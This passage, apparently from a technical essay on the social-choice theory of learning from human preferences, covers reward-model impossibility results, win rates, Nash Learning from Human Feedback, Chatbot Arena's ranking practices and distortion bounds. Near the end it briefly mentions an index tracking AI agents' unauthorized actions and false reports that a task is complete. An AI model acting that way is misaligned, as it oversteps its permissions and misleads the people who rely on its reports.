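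An example in the paper shows that the voting rule can change which output wins. Of the annotators, 30% rank three outputs 1-2-3, 45% rank them 2-3-1, and 25% rank them 3-1-2. Output 2 wins if we count only first-place votes. But if we eliminate output 3, which has the fewest first-place votes, and transfer its votes to those annotators' second choice, output 1 wins with 55%. (The paper swaps the two winners.) Two companies with the same annotators but different rules could therefore train their models toward different outputs, and Mishra recommends that developers disclose the rule they use.

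This is good advice, but Mishra's broader conclusion that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible goes further than Arrow's theorem does. The theorem rules out meeting all the conditions at once, and a developer can give one up. A reward model that can score each response freely already gives up independence because it follows the Borda count, and no annotator is a dictator under that rule.

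Mishra also relies on another of Sen's theorems, the liberal paradox, which is about rights rather than the measurement of utility. It shows that a group cannot always respect unanimous preferences while letting two people each decide a private matter. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers 3-1-2, from best to worst, and has the right to decide between 1 and 3, while another ranks them 1-2-3 and has the right to decide between 2 and 3. Answer 3 then beats 1, and 2 beats 3. But both annotators prefer 1 to 2, so every answer loses to another. (Mishra gives the second annotator the ranking 2-3-1, which produces no contradiction.) More data would not solve this problem either, because the axioms conflict.

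### How common are majority cycles?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so its ranking of responses cannot contain a cycle. If the majority preferences contain one, the scores must contradict at least one majority. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, we can order the responses so that each beats all those after it, then assign decreasing scores.

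The cause is again a conflict between requirements, because no scores can both follow every majority and form a ranking. The result holds for any scores and any link function, so a larger network would not help, and neither would knowing the exact vote on every pair.

To estimate how likely cycles are, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population's shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. The chance rises quickly with the number of responses. If three annotators rank responses at random, any given three responses have a 12/216, or 5.6%, chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

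Because real annotators do not rank responses at random, Liu and colleagues also considered a model in which some responses are more popular than others. They proved that the chance of a cycle still approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, provided that the differences in popularity are bounded. How many responses this takes depends on the size of those differences and the number of annotators. For a fixed set of responses that differ in popularity, adding annotators makes cycles less likely under this model, because the majorities increasingly follow the popularity order.

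Some patterns of disagreement do not produce cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities always form a ranking if an odd number of annotators each have an ideal summary length and, on either side of it, prefer summaries closer to that length. There is limited evidence on whether real votes produce cycles. The test on Arena votes described earlier found a small departure from any single set of scores, but it did not check specifically for majority cycles.

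A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. However, they prove that such an overall winner becomes less likely as responses are added. A developer who wants to maximize average utility has no reason to follow every majority, because average utilities are numbers and can't form a cycle. The more serious problem for that developer is that the averages can't be determined from votes.

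### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model can also fail because it is limited in which scores it can assign. A model that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for weights fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a broad class of similar losses. Such a model resembles a fixed language model with a single trainable layer added.

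This can happen with only four responses and three annotators. The example below adapts their construction. (Their published proof contains an incorrect set of weights, which Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note can be corrected.)

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranking by annotators 1 and 2 | Ranking by annotator 3 | Fitted reward |
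|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1st | 4th | 0.87 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.53 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |
| d | −0.01 | 0.005 | 3rd | 1st | −0.002 |

All three annotators prefer d to c, but for different reasons. The first two care mostly about feature 2, and d has slightly more of it. The third dislikes feature 1, and d has slightly less of it. The best Bradley-Terry fit to all their comparisons gives feature 1 a weight of 0.34 and feature 2 a weight of 0.19, so d loses more on feature 1 than it gains on feature 2 and scores lower than c.

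The fit has only two weights to account for all six pairs of responses. Pairs involving a or b have large differences in features, so changing the weights affects their loss much more than the loss for c and d. Responses c and d are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. A model that scored each response independently could raise d above c without changing anything else.

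The cause is therefore the restricted reward class, combined with a loss that favors fitting large differences over small ones. No ordinal information is missing, since the annotators' complete rankings are available. The axioms are also compatible. Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that always respects unanimous preferences and reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. The rule fills the ranking from the top. Among the responses that a linear reward can place next without reversing a unanimous preference, it picks the one with the most majority wins. These guarantees hold if each annotator's own ranking fits some linear reward.

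They also showed that discarding information makes the problem harder. In their linear setting, no rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair can always respect unanimity. Sometimes no linear reward can reproduce all the majority preferences, so the rule must reverse at least one. Without the size of each majority, it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous preference and may reverse either. The failure results from both the missing information and the restricted reward class.

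The result seems less important for a large group of annotators, because they are rarely unanimous. It matters more when the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Unanimity is common with only two or three principles, and if the reward fails to respect it, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic can get a higher reward.

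### Do richer reward models or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network of any fixed width of at least two with suitably bounded parameters. Their construction for polynomials uses more responses as the degree rises, with 4 for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proofs do not show how often the failure occurs in practice.

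The fit can also go wrong without any disagreement among annotators. In another of their examples, a single annotator consistently ranks three responses a-c-b. If the reward's weights have a fixed overall size, the best Bradley-Terry fit is determined mainly by the large difference between a and the others, and it ranks b above c. A restricted reward class can thus misrepresent one person's consistent preferences, even on a single prompt. This error concerns something the labels reveal, unlike the gap in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem.

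Changing which responses annotators compare can help a linear reward respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under suitable assumptions, it does so if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses are always the same distance apart. No kind of difference then dominates the fit. Real datasets will not meet these conditions exactly, and the reward can still fail to reproduce a majority ranking.

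Nasipuri and colleagues instead let the reward model depart from linearity by adding a separate correction to each response's score. They find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as their method for removing cycles allows. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings. With a weight of 1 on that feature, adding just over 1 to the middle response's score puts it first. A smaller weight would need a smaller correction.

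The size of the correction measures how badly the reward class fits the preferences. But the corrections apply only to responses in the dataset, so they cannot help score new ones. The researchers therefore also fitted a linear reward with a penalty for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real annotators' preferences, this reward violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model.

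*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, separating the effects of a restricted reward class from those of conflicting preferences. The embedding loss arises when the model's internal representation treats different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises when the model can distinguish responses but no single set of scores fits the pooled preferences. A majority cycle is enough to cause an agreement cost, but the cost can also arise when the majorities form a ranking, because the win rates may not fit any set of Bradley-Terry scores.

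In their example, three responses beat one another in a cycle, each with two-thirds of the vote. A coarse representation cannot distinguish the first response from the third, so it must predict a tie between them. Even with a finer representation that distinguishes all three, scores cannot reproduce these votes, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1, while the differences between scores must add up to zero.

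They conclude that a richer representation can reduce the embedding loss while increasing the agreement cost, so an intermediate representation can be better than a very simple or very rich one. In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate size often gave the lowest total loss.

The example does not show that more detail does harm, because the best scores predict a tie for every pair with either representation. The total avoidable loss is therefore the same, about 0.057 per pair of different responses. If the final scoring step can be any function, a richer representation cannot worsen the best possible fit, because the function can ignore the extra detail. So the advantage of intermediate sizes in the experiments probably comes from limits on the scoring function, the training or the amount of data, rather than from cycles alone.

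## Could the best model simply be the one that wins most comparisons?

Comparisons do not determine how much a model is worth to its developer in total, or how much utility a response gives people on average. A developer could instead pursue a goal that comparisons do determine, and call a model best if people prefer its responses most often. The usual measure is the win rate. To find the win rate of a model π against a rival π′, draw a prompt at random, get one response from each model, and ask a person which is better. The win rate is the probability that π's response wins:

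$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

Unlimited comparisons between the two models would fix this number, without any assumption about the link function or the noise in people's choices.

### Every win counts the same

In the example with one medical question and two everyday ones, model B wins two of the three comparisons, a 67% win rate against model A, although A is better overall by 99.6. The win rate therefore also involves a tradeoff between prompts, because it weights each prompt by how often users send it, regardless of how much depends on the answer.

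Noisy choices help a little. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, people choose A's medical response almost every time but B's better style only 55% of the time, so A wins 63% of comparisons overall. But no response can win more than 100% of the time, which limits how much one prompt can contribute. With eleven everyday questions instead of two, B would win 50.4% of comparisons, even though its gains would total only 2.2 against A's 100.

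The strongest defense of the win rate comes from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), who argue in *Preference learning made easy* that it is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. They set two requirements. When there is one prompt and each model always gives the same response to it, the evaluation must be an increasing function h of the probability that the model's response wins. The evaluation must also average in proportion to frequency, so that a response the model gives 30% of the time counts for 30%, and likewise for prompts and for the rival's responses. They prove that an evaluation meets both requirements exactly when it has the form

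$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y'}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big].$$

When h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Other common measures fail one of the requirements or need an extra assumption. For example, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs doesn't account for how likely the trained model is to produce those responses.

The proof is a good reason not to read more into preference data than they contain. It is a weaker reason to want the model with the highest win rate, because the requirements already settle the tradeoff between prompts by using the same function h for every prompt. If each prompt could have its own function, such as h(p) = a(x)p, a weighted win rate would satisfy the averaging requirement just as well.

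The choice of h can also change the winner. If h is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the formula gives the average utility difference. In the twelve-prompt example, B wins on the ordinary win rate, but A leads by about 8 per prompt on the log-odds version. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley-Terry model every h leads to the same best policy, but only if training can produce the best response to every prompt, so their result does not help a developer who must choose between A and B.

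Their experiments suggest that the exact objective matters less in practice than how well training optimizes it. Methods that directly maximize a form of win rate did worse than the theory predicted because they were hard to optimize. With DPO, lowering the loss does not always raise the win rate, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend measuring the win rate during training and using it to decide which saved version of the model to keep.

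### When no model beats all the others

A win rate also depends on the opponent. A model that beats every rival is the natural choice, but there may be no such model when majorities form a cycle. The maximal lottery handles cycles by choosing a probability distribution over responses instead of a single response. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn, and note that other researchers rediscovered it as the "von Neumann winner".

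Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to whole policies in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF). They describe training as a game in which one player chooses a policy π and the other chooses π′. The first player's payoff is the win rate P(π ≻ π′), and the second player's is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

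When both players use π\*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Each player then wins half the time, so π\* must have a win rate of at least 50% against every other policy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if the players may mix policies freely. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, π\* is the maximal lottery.

One of Munos and colleagues' examples has a population with three types of user and three possible responses. Each type is indifferent between the responses except for one pair. Type 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 always prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 always prefers 3 to 2. If type 1 makes up 20% of users and the other types 40% each, the responses win as follows:

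| | Against response 1 | Against response 2 | Against response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Response 2 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Response 3 | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Response 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2. To find the equilibrium, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of giving each response, and look for a mixture that wins exactly half the time against all three. Subtracting 50% from each entry in the table gives

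$$0.1\,p_2-0.2\,p_3=0,\qquad -0.1\,p_1+0.2\,p_3=0,\qquad 0.2\,p_1-0.2\,p_2=0.$$

So p₁ and p₂ are equal and p₃ is half as large, which means the policy gives each of the first two responses 40% of the time and the third 20% of the time. A rival that mixes the three responses also wins half the time, because its win rate is an average of three win rates of 50%.

If all three responses are equally common in the data, a reward model fitted to the same population gives response 1 the highest score. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF would produce a model that always gives response 1, and a rival that always gave response 2 would beat it 60% of the time. The RLHF solution is also unstable. If type 1 grew from just under a third of users to just over a third, while the other types stayed equal in size, the RLHF model would switch from always giving response 1 to always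 giving response 2, but the equilibrium would barely change.

To train toward the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues first fit a preference model that predicts how likely one response is to beat another. At each step, the current policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting model, and training raises the probability of responses that beat this opponent. With a KL penalty for both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium. They proved that the policy approaches it, at least when training can adjust the probability of each response separately.

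Munos and colleagues tried this on a summarization task, with another language model as the judge. The choice of opponent affected which model looked best. The RLHF model had the highest win rate against the starting model, 99.0%, compared with 98.2% for one of the NLHF models. But in a direct comparison, that NLHF model beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time. It also beat each of the other twelve models in the test, so there was no cycle at the top. Munos and colleagues do not claim that their method is better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned judges and they did not tune either carefully.

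### What the equilibrium leaves out

NLHF does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption, and no rival can beat its target policy in a majority of comparisons. If one response to a prompt beats all the others, the target policy always gives that response when it is unrestricted. Adding exact copies of a response does not change the result, although Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can. They also report that the maximal lottery has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility among methods that use anonymous comparisons.

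But the equilibrium depends only on how often responses win. If 51% of people choose one response and 49% choose the other, it always gives the majority's choice, even if the 49% have much more at stake. Like the win rate, it also weights all prompts equally. If the only feasible models are A and B from the medical example and the labels contain no errors, the equilibrium is B.

Randomizing between models can also be worse than picking one. In the earlier example where each prompt counted as one vote, a single developer valued three models at 11, 7 and 3, and each model beat one of the others on two prompts out of three. The equilibrium is to use each model a third of the time, for an average value of 7, but the developer would get 11 by always using the first model. A mixture can be a fair way to serve people with different tastes, but this example involves only one person's preferences.

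### How votes become a leaderboard

Public leaderboards use win rates to rank finished models. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026 and reported more than 5 million monthly users at the time.

As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, the site reveals the names of the two models only after the user has voted. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model a single score that does not vary with the prompt, the response or the user. The score summarizes the model's record, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Arena displays the scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

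A single score per model can hide large differences between tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated a model that beats a rival 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. It wins 76% of all comparisons if 80% of prompts are of the first kind, but only 34% if 20% are. Neither model is better at both kinds of task, so which one ranks higher depends on the mix of prompts that the site's visitors submit.

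The mix of prompts changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

Separate rankings for different subjects help with this. Arena added eight occupational categories, including medicine and healthcare, in November 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A clinic can therefore look only at results for medical prompts. Within that category, however, a dangerous error and a clumsy sentence can each lose a model one vote.

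### Which models meet, and for how long

The Bradley-Terry formula is only approximate, so a model's score can depend on which opponents it is compared with, much as the mix of responses affects a reward model. If the formula were exactly right, the opponents would affect only the precision of the score.

Singh and colleagues found that some models appeared far more often than others. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

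Removing models from a leaderboard can distort the ranking when the prompts change. In one simulation, four models were compared 2,000 times, with one kind of task dominating the first half and another the second. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order, because its score still reflected the earlier tasks. Removing too many models could also split the leaderboard into groups with no direct or indirect comparisons between them, and then the votes would not determine how the groups rank against each other.

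In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, and it now also publishes a list of retired models. The weighting can correct for some pairs meeting more often than others, but it cannot show how a retired model would have done on prompts that arrived after it was retired. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* therefore goes too far in claiming that the weighting keeps scores unbiased however the site chooses the matchups.

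### Picking the best of many entries

The most serious charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerns Arena's practice of letting developers test several versions of a model anonymously and then publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

A developer can gain from this through luck alone. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was within the margin of error, about 20 points for each score. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. With margins of this size, the expected gain is about 6 points for two identical copies and about 17 for ten.

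The size of the effect in practice depends on the number of votes. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would raise a win rate of 50% to 51.6%. The gain disappears as new votes come in. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest a larger gain, but their paper inconsistently reports about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena points out that these results depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena's estimate is more plausible for the gain from luck alone.

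If a developer chooses a version that Arena's users really do prefer, its advantage remains when new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Arena considers such selection useful because it helps developers find their best model, while Singh and colleagues consider it a way of fitting models to one website's audience. Whether it makes the released model better depends on whether the goal is to win these votes.

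Llama 4 shows how far winning comparisons can diverge from being the best model. Meta entered a different version from the one it released for download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the organizers called the entered version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

Access to Arena's data may help developers in the same way. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

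| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This does not show that the gains on ArenaHard were specific to Arena, because they might also have carried over to other open-ended conversations, which MMLU does not test. Arena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not measure gains in human votes.

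Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. Singh and colleagues reported that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and Arena answered that open models received 40.9%. Arena's figure includes models whose developers publish the weights but not the training data or code. Singh and colleagues counted those models separately, at 29.7%, so their comparable total is 38.6%. Both sides had a commercial interest, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to developers.

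Arena denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Willison was disappointed that its first response did not address the selective publication of scores. Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. This helps correct for lucky scores, but developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every score.

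### The leaderboard in 2026

The text leaderboard still uses a Bradley-Terry model, with several corrections. For its style-controlled rankings, LMArena adds features of the responses, such as length and formatting, to the formula, so that a language model gets less credit for wins that these features help explain. This is a judgment about what should count, because some users may find a well-formatted answer more useful. LMArena also gives each model a range of possible ranks to reflect the uncertainty in the scores. In one of its examples, the model with the third-highest score could rank anywhere from second to fifth.

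In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that users favored the answer on the left and answers from the company whose model they had been talking to, so it corrected for both. These chats contain more coding and longer, harder prompts, so a model's score can change even if the model and users' tastes stay the same.

Arena has also started to rank models without new votes. The AutoEval rankings, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 2026, use reward models trained on millions of past votes. Arena suggests using the rankings to pick promising models for a full evaluation. They can save time, but they have the same limits as the pairwise votes used to train the reward models.

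Rankings of AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, go further beyond pairwise choices. Since June 2026, Agent Arena has also used signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index that tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and false reports that a task is complete. Measures like these can separate serious failures from minor annoyances, but someone still has to decide how much each should count.

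## How far from the best model can comparisons lead?

The impossibility proofs show that a method that learns from comparisons will sometimes choose a worse model than it had to, but not how much worse. Voting theorists measure this kind of loss with a ratio called *distortion*, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006 and Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed further in 2012. It compares the average utility of the best available option with that of the option the method chooses:

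$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{u}\;\frac{\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{F}}\bar u(\pi)}{\bar u(\hat\pi)}.$$

Here π̂ is the method's choice, 𝓕 is the feasible set and ū is average utility. The symbol "sup" means the largest ratio over all the utilities that the analysis allows. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option. With a distortion of 4, it may choose an option with only a quarter of the best option's average utility. Halpern and colleagues also define distortion for a particular set of win rates, as the largest ratio over only the populations that could have produced them.

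Two papers from May 2025 applied the idea to language models. The voters are prompts in the paper by Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, and people in the other.

### Why utilities need a limit

The ratio has no upper limit unless something limits the utilities. Suppose the worse response to each prompt is worth 0. Then model A is worth 100 to the clinic in the earlier example and model B is worth 0.2, so choosing B gives a ratio of 500. If the accurate medical response were worth a million, the labels would stay the same but the ratio would be five million.

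Voting theorists often assume that no utility is negative and that each voter's utilities add up to 1, but some loss remains even then. Suppose that model A gives the better response to prompt 1 and model B gives the better response to prompt 2. If A's response to prompt 1 is worth 1 and the two responses to prompt 2 are worth almost exactly 0.5 each, A has a total of 1.5 and B has 0.5. If instead B's response to prompt 2 is worth 1 and the two responses to prompt 1 are worth almost exactly 0.5 each, the labels are the same but B's total is three times A's. A method that must pick one model from these labels can therefore pick the one with a third of the other's total. Tossing a coin reduces this factor from 3 to 1.5 on average.

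The loss can grow with the number of options. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reviews the classic results for voters who rank m options without error. The distortion of any rule that does not randomize grows at least in proportion to m². Randomizing can lower this, but not below the order of √m. The distortion of the Borda count, which fitted reward models follow, has no upper limit.

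### When prompts are the voters

Zhao and colleagues describe a language model as sorting queries into categories and applying a strategy from pretraining to each category. In their account, later training can change the sorting and the choice of strategies, but it adds no new strategies. Queries are like voters, strategies are like candidates, and categories are like electoral districts.

Their impossibility result, Theorem 3.3, also shows how large the loss can be. If a model has m strategies and queries far outnumber both strategies and categories, the best reachable model can be better than the trained one by a factor of order √m, even with perfect data and utilities that sum to 1 on every query.

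In a simplified version of the proof with 100 strategies, the queries fall into ten equal groups, and every internal category contains the same mix of all ten groups, however the model sorts the queries. With enough queries, a random division comes close to this. Strategy 1 ranks first for queries in group 1, strategy 2 ranks first for queries in group 2, and so on. The algorithm receives these rankings and chooses a strategy, or a random mixture of strategies, for each category. In each category, the shares of these ten strategies total at most 100%, so the algorithm must use at least one of them no more than 10% of the time.

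Now suppose that the choice of strategy matters only on the queries where this neglected strategy ranks first. On those queries, it is worth 1 and every other strategy is worth 0. On the remaining queries, all 100 strategies are worth about 0.01 each. Tiny differences in these values preserve the original rankings, so the algorithm would have seen the same data.

| Model | Value from the 10% of queries that matter | Value from the other 90% | Total |
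|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, at most | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Best reachable model | 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.109 |

The best model is 5.7 times as good as the one the comparisons select. This loss comes from not knowing how strong the preferences are on each query. It does not come from the unknown multipliers between prompts in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, because every query here has the same total utility.

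Theorem 3.4 reintroduces the multipliers. It assumes noisy choices, in which a response worth u₁ beats a response worth u₂ with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). A response worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and a response worth 0.009 beats one worth 0.001 equally often. Because the frequencies depend only on the ratio of the two utilities on the same query, they don't show how much the query matters. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can then be of order m instead of √m. With 100 strategies and 100 groups, the algorithm may use the neglected strategy only 1% of the time. If the only queries that matter are those that need this strategy, the best model is about 100 times as good.

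The logistic form of the Bradley-Terry model depends on differences between utilities rather than their ratios, so it would show how much each query matters, but only if β were the same for every query.

Neither theorem gives a figure for a real model. "Of order √m" leaves out a constant factor, nobody knows how many strategies a language model has in this sense, and the proofs use utilities chosen to make the algorithm perform badly. Zhao and colleagues also note that a few numerical scores would be enough to keep the loss bounded.

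### Do comparisons discourage careful reasoning?

Zhao and colleagues argue that their example of backtracking is a realistic case of this failure. In this table of invented numbers, the careful solution uses backtracking and the direct one does not:

| Kind of problem | Share of problems | Direct solution | Careful solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method works | 80% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Direct method fails | 20% | 0 | 0.9 |
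| Average | | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the model cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart in advance, it should always give the careful solution, even though the direct solution wins 80% of the comparisons. If the careful solution were worth only 0.7 on every problem, the labels would be the same, but always giving the direct solution would be better.

Real reasoning models seem to have trouble telling when they need to be careful. Zhao and colleagues studied how DeepSeek R1 solved ten problems and found that most of its backtracking corrected no error. They conclude that it learned to backtrack as a general habit because a more selective strategy was too hard to learn.

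To test whether preference labels would discourage backtracking, the researchers took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader test. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question. From the correct answers, the researchers picked one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro then acted as the annotator, following either instructions modeled on those for InstructGPT's labelers or a short request to pick the better answer. The table shows how often it preferred the answer without backtracking.

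| Answers compared | MATH, full instructions | MATH, short request | LiveBench, full instructions | LiveBench, short request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | 78% | 94% | 52% | 70% |
| Shortest of each kind | 72% | 78% | 56% | 70% |

The preference is clear on MATH and remains when both answers are the shortest of their kind, so length does not explain all of it. The LiveBench results are weaker. Their percentages fit a total of only 27 pairs, presumably because many questions did not yield both kinds of correct answer. The 52% would then be 14 pairs, against 11 in which the judge preferred backtracking, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

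The judge was also a language model from early 2025, and human annotators or newer models might choose differently. Both answers were correct and the direct one was easier to read, so the judge's choices were not mistakes. The harm would come if training on such labels made a model less careful on problems that require care. The researchers did not train a model on the labels, so this effect remains an inference.

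### When people are the voters

Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt and a population that disagrees about responses to it. Each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. Limiting utilities to this range rules out the preferences 10,000 times as strong as normal that appeared in one of Shirali and colleagues' proofs. It also makes β easier to interpret. At β = 5, for example, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

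Some loss is unavoidable even so. Suppose that β = 5 and there are 100 responses, one of which is special:

| Group | Share of people | Special response | Each other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | | 0.199 | 0.080 |

The minority picks the special response 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so overall it wins 0.199 × 99.3% + 0.801 × 37.8% = 50% of its comparisons. People are indifferent between the other responses, so those comparisons also split evenly. Every label is therefore equally likely to favor either response, and even unlimited data would not show which response is special. A method can only guess, and will average about 0.081, although 0.199 was available.

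The loss gets slightly worse as the number of responses grows and the majority's 0.1 shrinks toward zero. In the limit, Gölz and colleagues find that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.53 at β = 5.

The proof assumes that each person supplies only one comparison. If people compared the special response with two others, and their two choices were independent given their utilities, 31% would pick it both times, compared with 25% for any other response, so the data would reveal which response was special. With several comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues therefore prove the bound only for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other one. Most sensible voting rules have this property, but here it means they rarely choose the special response, because a tiny change to the utilities makes that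 response lose narrowly to all the others.

### Which methods come closest to the limit?

NLHF, which trains the policy that does best against its strongest rival, achieves the lowest distortion that this bound allows. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta[u(x)-u(y)]\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\Big[\tfrac14\,u(x)-\ell\,u(y)\Big],\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

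The ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point, and ℓ is the curve's average slope between 0 and β. When we average over people, the left side becomes x's win rate against y, minus one half, and the right side contains only average utilities. If x wins at least half the time, the right side cannot be negative, so the average utility of y is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of x. This factor equals the lower bound.

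The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every feasible policy, including the one with the highest average utility. At β = 5, its average utility is therefore at least 1/2.53, or 39%, of that policy's. The guarantee holds for any starting model, any limit on how far training can move the policy from that model, and any mix of responses in the data.

A reward model gives a weaker guarantee, because the response with the highest score only has to do well against the responses in the sample and may still lose to the best response in a direct comparison. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to compare both responses with the average response in the sample, which uses the inequality twice and squares the factor. They also construct populations that give a lower limit. The table shows the results for a reward model without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

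| β | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Distortion rises as people become more consistent, because their choices then provide less information about how strong their preferences are. When β is close to zero, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the whole range and distortion is close to its minimum, but measuring the win rates would take a huge number of labels.

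The next example adapts one of their constructions, with β = 5:

| Share of people | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
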